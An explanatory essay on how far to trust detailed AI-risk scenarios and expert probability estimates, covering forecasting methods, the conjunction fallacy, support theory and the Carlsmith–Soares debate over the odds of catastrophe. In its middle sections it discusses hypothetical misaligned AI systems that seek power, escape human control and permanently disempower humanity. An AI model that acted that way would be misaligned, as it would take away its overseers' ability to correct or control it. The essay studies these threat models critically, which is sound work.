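# How reliable detailed future scenarios are, and how expert communities shape estimates of AI risk

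## Scenarios, forecasts and risk estimates

Much of the public debate about danger from artificial intelligence (AI) relies on detailed stories of the coming years and on probabilities of catastrophe estimated by people who study the danger. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a well-known recent story, describes month by month how AI systems slip out of human control. The probabilities are often given as a single figure. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, for example, set out a chain of premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), and in a May 2022 note he put the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at more than 10%.

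This material raises the questions of how far to trust a detailed story about AI and how far to trust probability estimates from people who chose to work on AI danger, many of whom presumably already thought the danger was serious. Both questions also arise in other fields, and the tools for answering them come mostly from psychology and forecasting research.

### Stories, and claims that someone can mark

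A scenario is a connected story of how events might unfold, with particular actors, steps and often dates. A forecast is a claim about the future, with a probability or a date, that someone can later judge right or wrong. "There is a 70% chance that the new bridge opens before June" is a forecast. An account of how the bridge gets built, with a strike in March and a change of contractor in April, is a scenario. To check a scenario's accuracy, a reader must first decide which parts the writer meant as predictions.

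Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in an interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but a specific story gives other people something definite to dispute, even if the story is unlikely. His team chose what they thought most likely on the main points, then added details they knew were individually unlikely.

The most likely single path can still be an unlikely one. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something wild happens. In any given month, the most likely outcome is that nothing wild happens, so a writer who always picks the most likely next step will produce three uneventful years. If the months are independent, the chance of 36 quiet months in a row is 0.97^36, or about 33%, so this path would be wrong about two times in three. It is still far more likely than any other single path. A path with one wild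 event in a specified month, for example, has a chance of about 1%.

Forecast dates have a related problem. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that surprises can delay a sequence of events by more than they can hasten it. A war can add years to a schedule of months, but good luck can't save more than those months. The modal date (the single most likely one) therefore tends to be earlier than the median date (the one with half the probability on each side). At the AI Futures Project, 2027 was the modal year, and the writers' medians were somewhat later.

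### Probability as degree of belief

A risk estimate is the probability that a person or group gives to a stated catastrophe by a stated date. It is a degree of belief. An insurer can count crashes and report that 2% of drivers in a city crash each year, but nobody can count how often AI destroys civilisations. Someone who says 10% claims to be about as confident of the catastrophe as of drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. Carlsmith offers his figures as degrees of belief. He thinks he can communicate his best guesses better with numbers than with a phrase like "significant risk", and that using numbers makes disagreement more productive.

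Estimates of extinction risk are hard to check against outcomes. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%. If humanity survives past 2100, that single outcome cannot settle which estimate was closer, because both forecasters considered survival likely. If humanity is extinct, nobody will be left to check. The estimates can therefore be judged only indirectly, by the reasons behind them, the outcomes of similar cases, and the forecasters' records on other questions.

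The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that the indirect checks fail as well. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that such estimates may be mere guesses, which readers take more seriously because they come as numbers. This criticism is partly fair, because writing "10%" adds no evidence. But numbers can reveal a hundredfold disagreement between two people who might both have called the risk "significant".

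### The inside view and the outside view

Suppose a builder estimates that a house extension will take fourteen weeks: three for the foundations, five for the walls and roof, and six for the interior. His last ten extensions each took between twenty and thirty weeks. He reached his estimate by the inside view, which means judging a case by reasoning about its own causes and details. The outside view means judging a case by how similar cases turned out, which here gives twenty to thirty weeks. This longer estimate allows for problems such as a late delivery or a sick plumber without anyone having to foresee them.

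In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes how he and Amos Tversky came to the distinction. In the 1970s he led a team writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making. Its members privately estimated how long a finished draft would take, and their answers clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert about comparable teams. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished, and he could think of none that had finished in under seven years. The book took eight more years. Kahneman warns that the close match with the expert's recollection was a fluke and proves nothing about the method. It may be more telling that the expert already knew of these cases when he gave an estimate in line with everyone else's.

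Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), blame overly optimistic forecasts on the inside view, because it anchors predictions on plans and scenarios. A detailed AI scenario is largely the inside view written out at length. "Optimistic" here means predicting powerful AI too early, as a builder might predict finishing a project too early, whether or not the writer welcomes powerful AI.

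Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, turned the outside view into a procedure, described in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013). The forecaster picks a class of similar past projects, works out how their results were distributed, and places the current project within that distribution. None of the several hundred project forecasts that Flyvbjerg and his colleagues had reviewed used this method. He concedes that the right class is harder to choose when precedents are scarce, as they are for AI.

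People in debates about AI now use the term "outside view" loosely. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, complained in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* that they apply it to extrapolating trends, deferring to surveys, and even the feeling that a claim sounds too weird to be true. These habits then get credit that only forecasting from a proper set of past cases has earned. A loose analogy with one or two past events hasn't earned that credit either.

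### The choice of past cases

An outside view relies on a set of similar past cases, called its reference class. Any one case belongs to many such sets, and different sets give different probabilities. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this the problem of the reference class. A stock example is John Smith, a 50-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis. His estimated chance of living to 61 depends on whether it comes from a table for Englishmen of 50 or one for people with tuberculosis.

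Philosophers disagree about how serious the reference class problem is. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) reports Alan Hájek's view that basically every interpretation of probability faces some version of it. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) denies that it is a real problem. It argues that different mortality tables yield different predictions, and that this is a difficulty only for theories that assume each event has one true probability. Even if that is right, a government deciding how much to spend on a danger still has to choose which prediction to use.

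Estimates of AI risk depend heavily on which past cases one compares AI to. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, which he calls a rough, non-academic exercise, Zach Freitas-Groff (2023) looked for past cases that could bear on human extinction from superhuman AI over roughly fifty years. If AI resembles the arrival of a more capable species, the relevant cases include the large animals that died out after humans reached their lands and the island birds that invasive mammals wiped out. His weighted average for that class is about 6.7%. If AI is one more threatening invention, the average is about 3.9%. If it belongs with other alleged threats to human existence, such as asteroids, supernovae and biological attack, the average is about 0.005%, less than a thousandth of the figure for new species.

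No invention has ever wiped out humanity, so the number for inventions can't be based on an observed frequency of extinction. Freitas-Groff used a standard statistical rule for such cases (a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior), under which *n* cases without an extinction give a probability of 0.5/(*n* + 1) for the next one. Ten such cases yield about 4.5%, and a hundred yield about 0.5%. An analyst who counts broad categories of invention will therefore get a much higher answer than one who counts each invention separately, even before either considers any facts about AI. Freitas-Groff's results for this class range from 0.61% to 6.33%.

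Past predictions of doom are also an awkward reference class because of a selection effect. If a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to record it. This partly explains why all the predictions that sceptics cite have failed.

Critics call the resulting exchange "reference-class tennis" because each side picks the past cases that suit it. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that none of the proposed classes bears on the central uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. He seems right about this use of the method, which is much better at identifying a disagreement (such as whether AI is more like a new species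 or a new machine) than at establishing a probability.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Others can check a forecaster's accuracy on questions that resolve. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about 80% of them occur. Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

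The Brier score picks up that difference. For a single forecast it is

(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower is better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average across many questions. Saying 50% to everything earns 0.25 whatever happens. The rain forecaster who always says 30% averages 0.21, while a rival who correctly separates the days with a 90% chance of rain from those with a 10% chance averages 0.09. The formula also rewards candour: a person who believes 80% can expect the best score by saying 80%, and a worse one by inflating it to 95% or hedging at 60%.

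The score can barely measure skill at forecasting rare catastrophes. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster F who always knows and states the true probability, and a forecaster G who does the same but never goes below 1%. F is better, but they calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of the better record under the Brier score, and about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, a common alternative. Their calculation inflates these totals by having F and G answer different questions, so that luck in the questions obscures the difference in skill. A rough calculation for the Brier score gives a number closer to a hundred thousand if both answer the same questions. That is still far more than any forecasting tournament includes, so a good record on everyday questions is very weak evidence of whether someone's 1% for a catastrophe should have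 been 0.01%.

### Who gives the estimates, and of what

Superforecasters, a term from Philip Tetlock's forecasting research, are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments. Domain experts are people chosen for a study because of their work or publications on its subject. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in the tournament, which was held in 2022. The experts came from various fields related to existential risk, and only some specialized in AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

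We can't tell from their credentials whether the superforecasters or the AI experts are more believable about 2100. The superforecasters earned that title on short-term questions, mostly in fields like geopolitics. The AI experts know the technology, but some may have started studying AI risk because they were already worried about it.

The wording of the question also matters. In that tournament, "extinction" meant a fall in the human population to below 5,000, and a "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of people within five years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. An existential catastrophe is broader than extinction because it also covers a permanent collapse or humanity's permanent loss of control, which could leave billions alive. Carlsmith finds "permanent human disempowerment" less ambiguous. The term "extremely bad outcome", which the research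 group AI Impacts has used in its surveys of AI researchers, is looser than any of these. The question gives human extinction as an example and leaves respondents to decide what else counts.

Extinction is only one form of existential catastrophe, so a consistent person cannot consider extinction more likely than existential catastrophe from the same cause by the same date. The two probabilities can differ widely. Freitas-Groff's averages for extinction by 2070 range from about 0.03% to 4%, depending on how he combines his classes. His averages for the share of present human resources that AI would come to control range from about 16% to 26%. He expects the existential risk to fall between these two ranges. Two people who give estimates of 2% and 15% may therefore hold the same view of the future, if one means extinction and the other means any permanent loss of control.

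## Why each added detail makes a scenario less probable

A scenario comes true only if all of its parts do. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the new bridge opens before June. The chance that it opens before June after a strike in March can't be more than 70%, because every future with both the strike and the opening is also a future with the opening. For any two claims A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

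By the conjunction rule, adding a detail to a scenario cannot make it more probable. This holds however well the detail fits the story, although people often feel that a well-chosen detail makes a story more likely.

### Multiplying the steps

The chain rule gives the cost of each added step:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(B | A) is the probability of B in futures where A has happened. If each of a scenario's ten steps has an 80% chance given the steps before it, the whole scenario has a probability of 0.8^10, or about 11%. At 90% per step, the probability is about 35%.

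The word "given" matters a great deal. Suppose a builder needs ten deliveries to arrive on time, all from one supplier. There is a 50% chance that the supplier is well run, in which case each delivery has a 98% chance of being on time. Otherwise each has a 62% chance. Any single delivery, taken alone, has an 80% chance. But the chance that all ten arrive on time is

0.5 × 0.98^10 + 0.5 × 0.62^10 ≈ 41%

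which is almost four times the 11% that comes from multiplying 80% by itself. The chain rule still holds here. After nine punctual deliveries the builder can be nearly sure that the supplier is well run, so the tenth deserves about 97%. Dependence can also work the other way. If two rival firms each have a 50% chance of winning the same contract, the chance that both win it is zero, not 25%.

### Details that carry the conclusion

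A scenario might say that a named company loses control of an AI system in March 2029. Suppose there is a 20% chance that some company loses control of such a system by 2035 and, if that happens, a one in five chance that it happens at the named company and a one in fifty chance that it happens in the named month. The full story then has a 0.08% chance, but the main claim, that some company loses control by 2035, still has a 20% chance. The company and the month only illustrate that claim, so showing that they are wrong does not refute it.

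One can test a detail by changing it and asking whether the conclusion still follows. The conclusion often holds if a date moves by months but not if it moves by decades. Nate Soares of MIRI, in his *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, expects disaster if artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) arrives soon. He would give humanity much better odds if it came after 2070, so a long delay would weaken his main claim as well as his timing.

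### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* makes a six-premise argument without naming companies or months. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would allow them to do. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". He calls a system misaligned if it would seek power in ways nobody intended because of problems with its objectives. All six premises concern the period up to 2070, and the probability he gives each one assumes that the earlier premises are true.

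| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
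| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the product to 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for disasters that could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, somebody might build the system that causes the disaster out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%, but gave no reason for the change and no new figures for the separate premises.

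The two premises at 40% lower the total most. On premise 3, Carlsmith expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before anyone deploys a system, and he is unsure how hard it would be to build one that behaves safely in the conditions it actually meets. On premise 5, he notes that $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far from the loss of all human control. Raising both premises to 80% and leaving the rest unchanged would give a total of about 21%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all of the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. The 5% is therefore very uncertain, because it comes from multiplying very rough estimates.

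He also sees weaknesses in the method. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and if they tend to avoid high probabilities, every extra premise lowers the answer. As a partial check, he cut the argument to three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak support, since he already knew the first answer and tried to keep his numbers consistent. He adds that a very short argument can hide necessary steps. Even in its general form, his argument felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he tried to allow for that in his figures.

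### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, thinks people shouldn't estimate a scenario's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its stages. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains his objection with an election forecast. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to get through and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and 0.5^6 is about 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of the nomination, which he won.

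Yudkowsky mainly objects that forecasters set the later conditional probabilities too low. When Silver imagined Trump at the fifth stage, he was probably still picturing the weak candidate of August, although a candidate who reached that stage would already have beaten expectations four times. As a rough illustration, suppose Silver had allowed a 15% chance that Trump was a very strong campaigner who would pass each stage with 90% probability, and had otherwise given him a 43% chance per stage. Trump's chance of passing the first stage would still have been 50%, but his chance of passing all six would have been about 8.5%. After he had passed four, his chance of passing the last two would have been about 67%.

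A list of stages can also leave out other routes to the outcome. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump collected enough delegates to avoid one. Dividing the stages more finely also tends to lower the estimate, because people prefer middling probabilities, and this gives a sceptic who wants a low answer a reason to keep dividing. A step with a 50% probability can be split into two steps at about 71% each without changing the estimate, but a forecaster who gives both halves 50% has cut it to 25% without any new evidence.

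The election is only one case, and events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. In the post-mortem that *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016) quotes, Silver wrote that 2% or 5% had been too low but 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate. Multiplication may not have been the only cause of his error. Morris (2016) reported in Fortune that Silver's team had also compared Trump to earlier flimsy candidates such as Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann. That comparison gives a low probability even without multiplying stages.

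Soares makes the same objection to Carlsmith's estimate in his *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, observing that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up near 1 in 2^*n*. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Soares's own quick figures for the three premises were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His figures for the six premises came to 69%. Using six premises lowered his answer by only eight points, so the number of premises can't explain much of the gap between his 77% and Carlsmith's 5%. Soares takes a gap that large as a sign that they disagree about AI.

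Part of that disagreement is about how likely premise 5 is if premise 4 is true. Soares thinks few systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage yet too weak to kill everyone, which would put the probability of premise 5 well above Carlsmith's 40%. Carlsmith replied that he was sympathetic and had thought about revising premise 5 for this reason. Doubling it to 80% would by itself raise his total to about 10%.

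Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. In his reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman points out that he did use conditional probabilities, and that he sees only one serious route from freezing to revival. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up. He concedes that it is very hard to judge a step as if several surprising earlier steps had already come true. An early version of his estimate also had many categories of "other" problems, which together gave a 75% chance of failure.

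Kaufman defends the method more generally by pointing to online sales, where businesses often estimate what share of people will get through each step towards a purchase. He says multiplying these shares works much better than guessing the overall share. The comparison only partly supports him, because a business can measure its conditional probabilities by counting how many people go from one page to the next, which nobody can do for Carlsmith's fifth premise. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) claims that multiplying stages gives systematically low answers, and its author is 75% confident that the post's claims are largely correct. The evidence for either side is thin, since it consists of two disputed examples and an analogy with sales.

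### Many routes to disaster

Adding alternatives to a claim makes it more probable, because only one of them has to be true. Suppose disaster could come by any of three independent routes, each with a 10% chance. The chance of escaping all three is 0.9^3, or about 73%, so the chance of disaster is about 27%. Logicians call a claim of the form "A or B or C" a disjunction.

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (writing as So8res, 2022) puts the probability of disaster from AGI within our lifetimes above 90%, because avoiding it requires so many things to go right. There has to be a workable plan for using early AGI to keep the world safe, and a leading organisation has to accept it and have time to carry it out. Researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. Managers have to tell real solutions from false ones under great pressure, and their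 staff must not leak the technology. Soares thinks a failure at almost any of these points would lead to disaster.

MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) makes a similar claim about the narrower question of whether AI with human-level skill in science and engineering would quickly outperform people. On this view, any one of many advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough. Even if this is right, it makes only one step of the argument more probable. Carlsmith objects that any such disaster still requires at least two things: AI has to arrive, and humanity has to die as a result. If powerful AI has a 65% chance of arriving and then opens three independent routes to disaster, each with a 10% chance, the overall chance of disaster is 0.65 × 27%, or about 18%.

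The figure of 27% also depends on the routes being independent. If all three had the same cause and always occurred together, the total would be 10%. Shared causes raise the probability that every step in a chain occurs, but lower the probability that at least one of several routes leads to disaster. A worried writer can inflate the estimate by listing ten supposedly independent routes at 10% each, which give a total of 65%, as easily as a sceptic can shrink it by dividing a scenario into more stages.

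Making one route to disaster less likely can make another more likely. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) notes that restricting access to powerful models may help against some dangers, but can make it easier for a few people to concentrate power. Suppose the restriction lowers one risk from 10% to 5% and raises the other from 10% to 15%. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster stays at about 19%, but a government that counted only the first change would conclude that the overall risk had fallen.

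Soares accepts that his routes are correlated, mainly because they all depend on how competent humanity is, so he considers survival more likely than the product of his separate requirements' probabilities. The chance of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. If there were a 20% chance that people would become competent enough to solve all of the problems, the chance of survival would be about 20% whether he listed five problems or fifty. His high estimate therefore depends much less on the length of the list than on his low opinion of how institutions behave. He cites the American government's response to COVID-19 as evidence. In their exchange, Carlsmith pointed to the strong public reactions to the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters.

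### Floors and ceilings

A forecast of safety is also a conjunction if safety requires many things to go well. In an example from his comments on Carlsmith, Soares supposes that humanity can survive to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and the research culture handles the problem competently. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares says these aren't his own numbers. The same cautious habits can therefore produce a low probability of disaster or of survival, depending on which outcome the forecaster divides into steps.

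The two calculations are compatible because both give a minimum chance of catastrophe. Carlsmith's six premises are together enough for a catastrophe, so the product of their probabilities means the chance of catastrophe is at least 5%. The three conditions in Soares's example are each supposed to be necessary for survival, so the chance of survival is at most their product, 22.5%, and the chance of catastrophe is at least 77.5%.

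The ceiling doesn't hold if humanity can survive without one of the conditions, which Carlsmith thinks is possible. For example, people could succeed with less than 20 years, or a mediocre research community could solve an easy problem. If the chance of survival without the full set were 30%, the total would rise from 22.5% to about 46%. A commenter on So8res's post, titotal, pointed out that it also assumes an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that human reasoning is weak compared with what machines could achieve. He cited AlphaGo Zero, which overtook 2,500 years of human play at Go after about 72 hours of self-play. He agreed that this doesn't prove the same for science and engineering. The example is a reason to give the missing premise a high probability, but the premise still belongs in the calculation.

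A lower bound can be far below the true probability if most catastrophes don't fit the listed premises. Carlsmith doubts that the cases his premises miss account for half of the probability, since almost any scenario in which power-seeking AI causes a catastrophe includes great damage and the loss of human control. Even if the missed cases did account for half, his 5% estimate would only double to 10%, which is still far below 77%. Most of the difference must therefore come from the probabilities he gives to the steps.

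Whether multiplying probabilities is misleading therefore depends on the claim. Carlsmith's example of a truly conjunctive claim is that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. These events are almost unrelated, so multiplying their probabilities is the right method. The steps in a chief executive's detailed plan for a company are related, because the chief executive will push for each of them. When a common factor links the steps, Carlsmith recommends making it a separate premise, as the calculation about Trump's strength as a campaigner did.

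Separate steps also make it easier to see where forecasters disagree. In the three-premise version, Carlsmith's estimates give a total of about 5%. Replacing only his probability that APS systems arrive by 2070 with Soares's raises the total to about 6%. Using Soares's figure only for the difficulty of building aligned systems gives about 12%, and using it only for the chance that deployed misaligned systems cause a catastrophe gives about 22%. Carlsmith and Soares disagree much more about whether people can keep such systems under control than about when the systems will arrive.

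## Why added detail makes a scenario more convincing

Adding a detail can't make a scenario more probable, but it often leads people to give the scenario a higher probability. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman found this effect in students, doctors and professional forecasters.

### The forecasters and the invasion of Poland

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at an international congress on forecasting in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that relations would be completely suspended, both in 1983. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension and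 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

The second group gave its event more than three times the probability that the first group gave, even though the second event is only one of the ways the first could happen. No single forecaster contradicted himself, because each saw only one version. Eliezer Yudkowsky notes in *Conjunction Fallacy* that this design rules out a misreading, because people who had never seen the invasion version can't have taken the plain question to mean "a suspension without an invasion". Readers of a published scenario are in a similar position, since they seldom see the bare event next to it.

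The direction of the difference is better established than its size. The forecasters chose from nine options between "less than 0.01%" and "50% or more", and moving up one option, from 0.1% to 0.5%, multiplies the estimate by five. Two other questions gave differences in the same direction. Students put the chance of a North American flood that drowned more than 1,000 people at 2.2%, and the chance of a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood at 3.1%. The forecasters put the chance of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and the chance of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that the oil effect was smaller because anyone who imagines a large fall in consumption already thinks of prices.

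A detail may persuade most when it supplies a cause the reader had not thought of. In one study, students ranked the possible findings of a police investigation into a convicted smuggler by how likely they were. On average, they judged "he killed one of his employees" less likely than "he killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police", although he could have killed an employee for many other reasons.

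### Causes and good fits

Tversky and Kahneman think people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is if its cause happens than how likely both are to happen. A suspension of relations seems quite likely if Poland is invaded. A forecaster who starts from that thought may not lower the estimate enough for the chance that no invasion happens.

Tversky and Kahneman tested whether the causal link matters with a question about a man picked at random from a health survey. Of 115 students, 58% thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the question instead combined one man's heart attack with an unrelated man's age, the share making this error fell to 29%. The details were equally common in both versions, but in the second the age could no longer help explain the heart attack.

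A detail can also persuade because it suits a character. In the best-known example, Linda is described as 31, single and outspoken, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. When 142 students chose between "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement", 85% said the second was more probable. Feminist activism fits Linda's description so well that it makes up for the poor fit of the bank job. Similarly, a scenario in which an AI company cuts corners to beat a rival may seem probable because many readers expect companies to behave that way.

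Some people may judge how probable a story is by averaging the probabilities of its parts. Irvine found that most people who judged a legal case averaged the strength of its elements, and that fewer than 10% multiplied. Averaging a part at 20% with a part at 80% gives 50%, although the probability of both can't exceed 20%. But averaging can't explain every error, because an average is never higher than both of the numbers averaged. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 96 students about a runner, 48% thought that a fast second half-mile together with a mile under four minutes was more probable than either one alone.

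### Whether the wording is to blame

People may misread the Linda question by taking "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, because it appears next to "bank teller and feminist". Tversky and Kahneman therefore changed the plain option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% of 75 students still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. In another group, 56% chose the feminist bank teller when asked which option they would bet on to win $10. Training helped more, with only 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses making the error in a rating version of the question.

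The psychologist Gigerenzer (1991) doubts that such answers are errors. In his view, probability theory concerns how often things happen in a long series, so it doesn't apply to a single case such as Linda. He and Ralph Hertwig also argue that "probable" can mean "plausible" in everyday speech, and that people reasonably assume the experimenter described Linda's character for a reason. If people take the question to be which description is more believable, their answer is not a mistake about probability.

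The wording of the question affects how often people make this error. In another version of the heart-attack question, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men of any age who had had one. The error rate dropped to 25% when the question asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, and to 11% when students first had to say how many of the men were over 55. Tversky and Kahneman accept that counting people makes it easier to see that one group lies inside the other.

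Neither criticism explains the Istanbul result very well. The forecasters gave numerical probabilities, and each saw only one version of the question. Even for a single event, a person who bet using both groups' average estimates would pay more for a ticket that wins only if the invasion and the suspension both happen than for one that wins on any suspension. This would be a mistake under any interpretation of "probability."

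Later experiments found the same error, at rates that varied with the conditions. Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin (2010) repeated the Linda question and found fewer errors when they paid people for correct answers, and far fewer when people could consult one another. Expert knowledge seems to help less. In the 1983 work, practising internists judged a typical and an untypical symptom together more likely than the untypical one alone in 91% of cases on average. Discover's *What Happens When Medical Physicians Miscalculate Probabilities* describes a more recent survey of 215 physicians, who made the same kind of error about a difficult birth and a growth in the lung. These rates don't measure how often ordinary scenarios mislead readers, because Tversky and Kahneman designed their questions to produce the error.

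### Support theory

The invasion of Poland narrows the event, but a writer can also add detail without narrowing it, by listing the ways the event could happen. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" is the same event as "death from an accident", but people tend to give the longer description a higher probability. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler explain this by proposing that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities.

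In the theory, each description has some support, which is the strength of the evidence that a person finds for it. The judged probability of A against its alternative B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s stands for support. If A₁ and A₂ are separate cases that together make up A, the theory assumes that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

so listing the cases, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, can raise support but not lower it. Suppose a commuter has 2 units of support for "the train will be late" and 8 for "the train will be on time". The judged chance of a late train is 2/10, or 20%. A list of causes (signal failure, snow, a sick driver, anything else) might raise the support for lateness to 4, and the judged chance would then be 4/12, or 33%. If the commuter also thought through the reasons why trains run on time, and the support for that doubled to 16, the answer would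 return to 20%.

*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) tested the theory on 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv. Each read about the same 67-year-old man in hospital with a heart attack and estimated the probability of one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
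| Lives more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Only one of these outcomes can happen, so the total should be 100%. Each physician apparently gave too much weight to the outcome named in the question and too little to the three left out. With only two outcomes, the excess disappeared: medical students in Toronto gave the same patient a 78% chance of surviving his hospital stay or a 21% chance of dying during it, a total of 99%. This suggests that people don't simply overrate whatever they are asked about. But in the experiments reported in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found two-outcome totals both above and below 100%.

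Unpacking has similar effects in other professions. In *Auditor Probability Judgments* (2003), experienced accountants more than doubled the likelihood they gave to a hypothesis about a client when the researchers split it into four equivalent ones. In *Probabilistic reasoning and clinical decision making*, 84 doctors gave probabilities for the possible causes of a patient's chest pain. Their totals averaged 137% but ranged from 44% to 290%, so some doctors' totals were too low. Karmarkar (2022) summarizes earlier research as showing that listing causes generally raises the judged likelihood of an outcome, but Steven Sloman and colleagues (2004) found that listing atypical cases can lower it.

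A list can change what people do as well as what they believe. Redelmeier and colleagues described a patient with fever and headache to 148 medical students. One version mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, and 20% of students recommended a brain scan. The other version added four serious conditions, and 32% recommended the scan, although the patient's symptoms were the same. Likewise, a report that lists five ways for AI to cause a disaster, but covers every safe future with "or things go well", could make costly precautions look more urgent than if it spelled out the safe futures too.

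### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Consultants sell scenario exercises to businesses as a cure for overconfidence. Clients imagine a wider range of futures than they normally would and build a full story about how each could come about (Econlib 2006). Philip Tetlock tested the method on political experts, using the futures of Japan and of Canada, including the possible secession of Quebec, and reported the results in his book *Expert Political Judgment*. As the experts worked through more detailed possibilities, they found many of them plausible and raised their probabilities without lowering the others enough, so the probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to well over 1.

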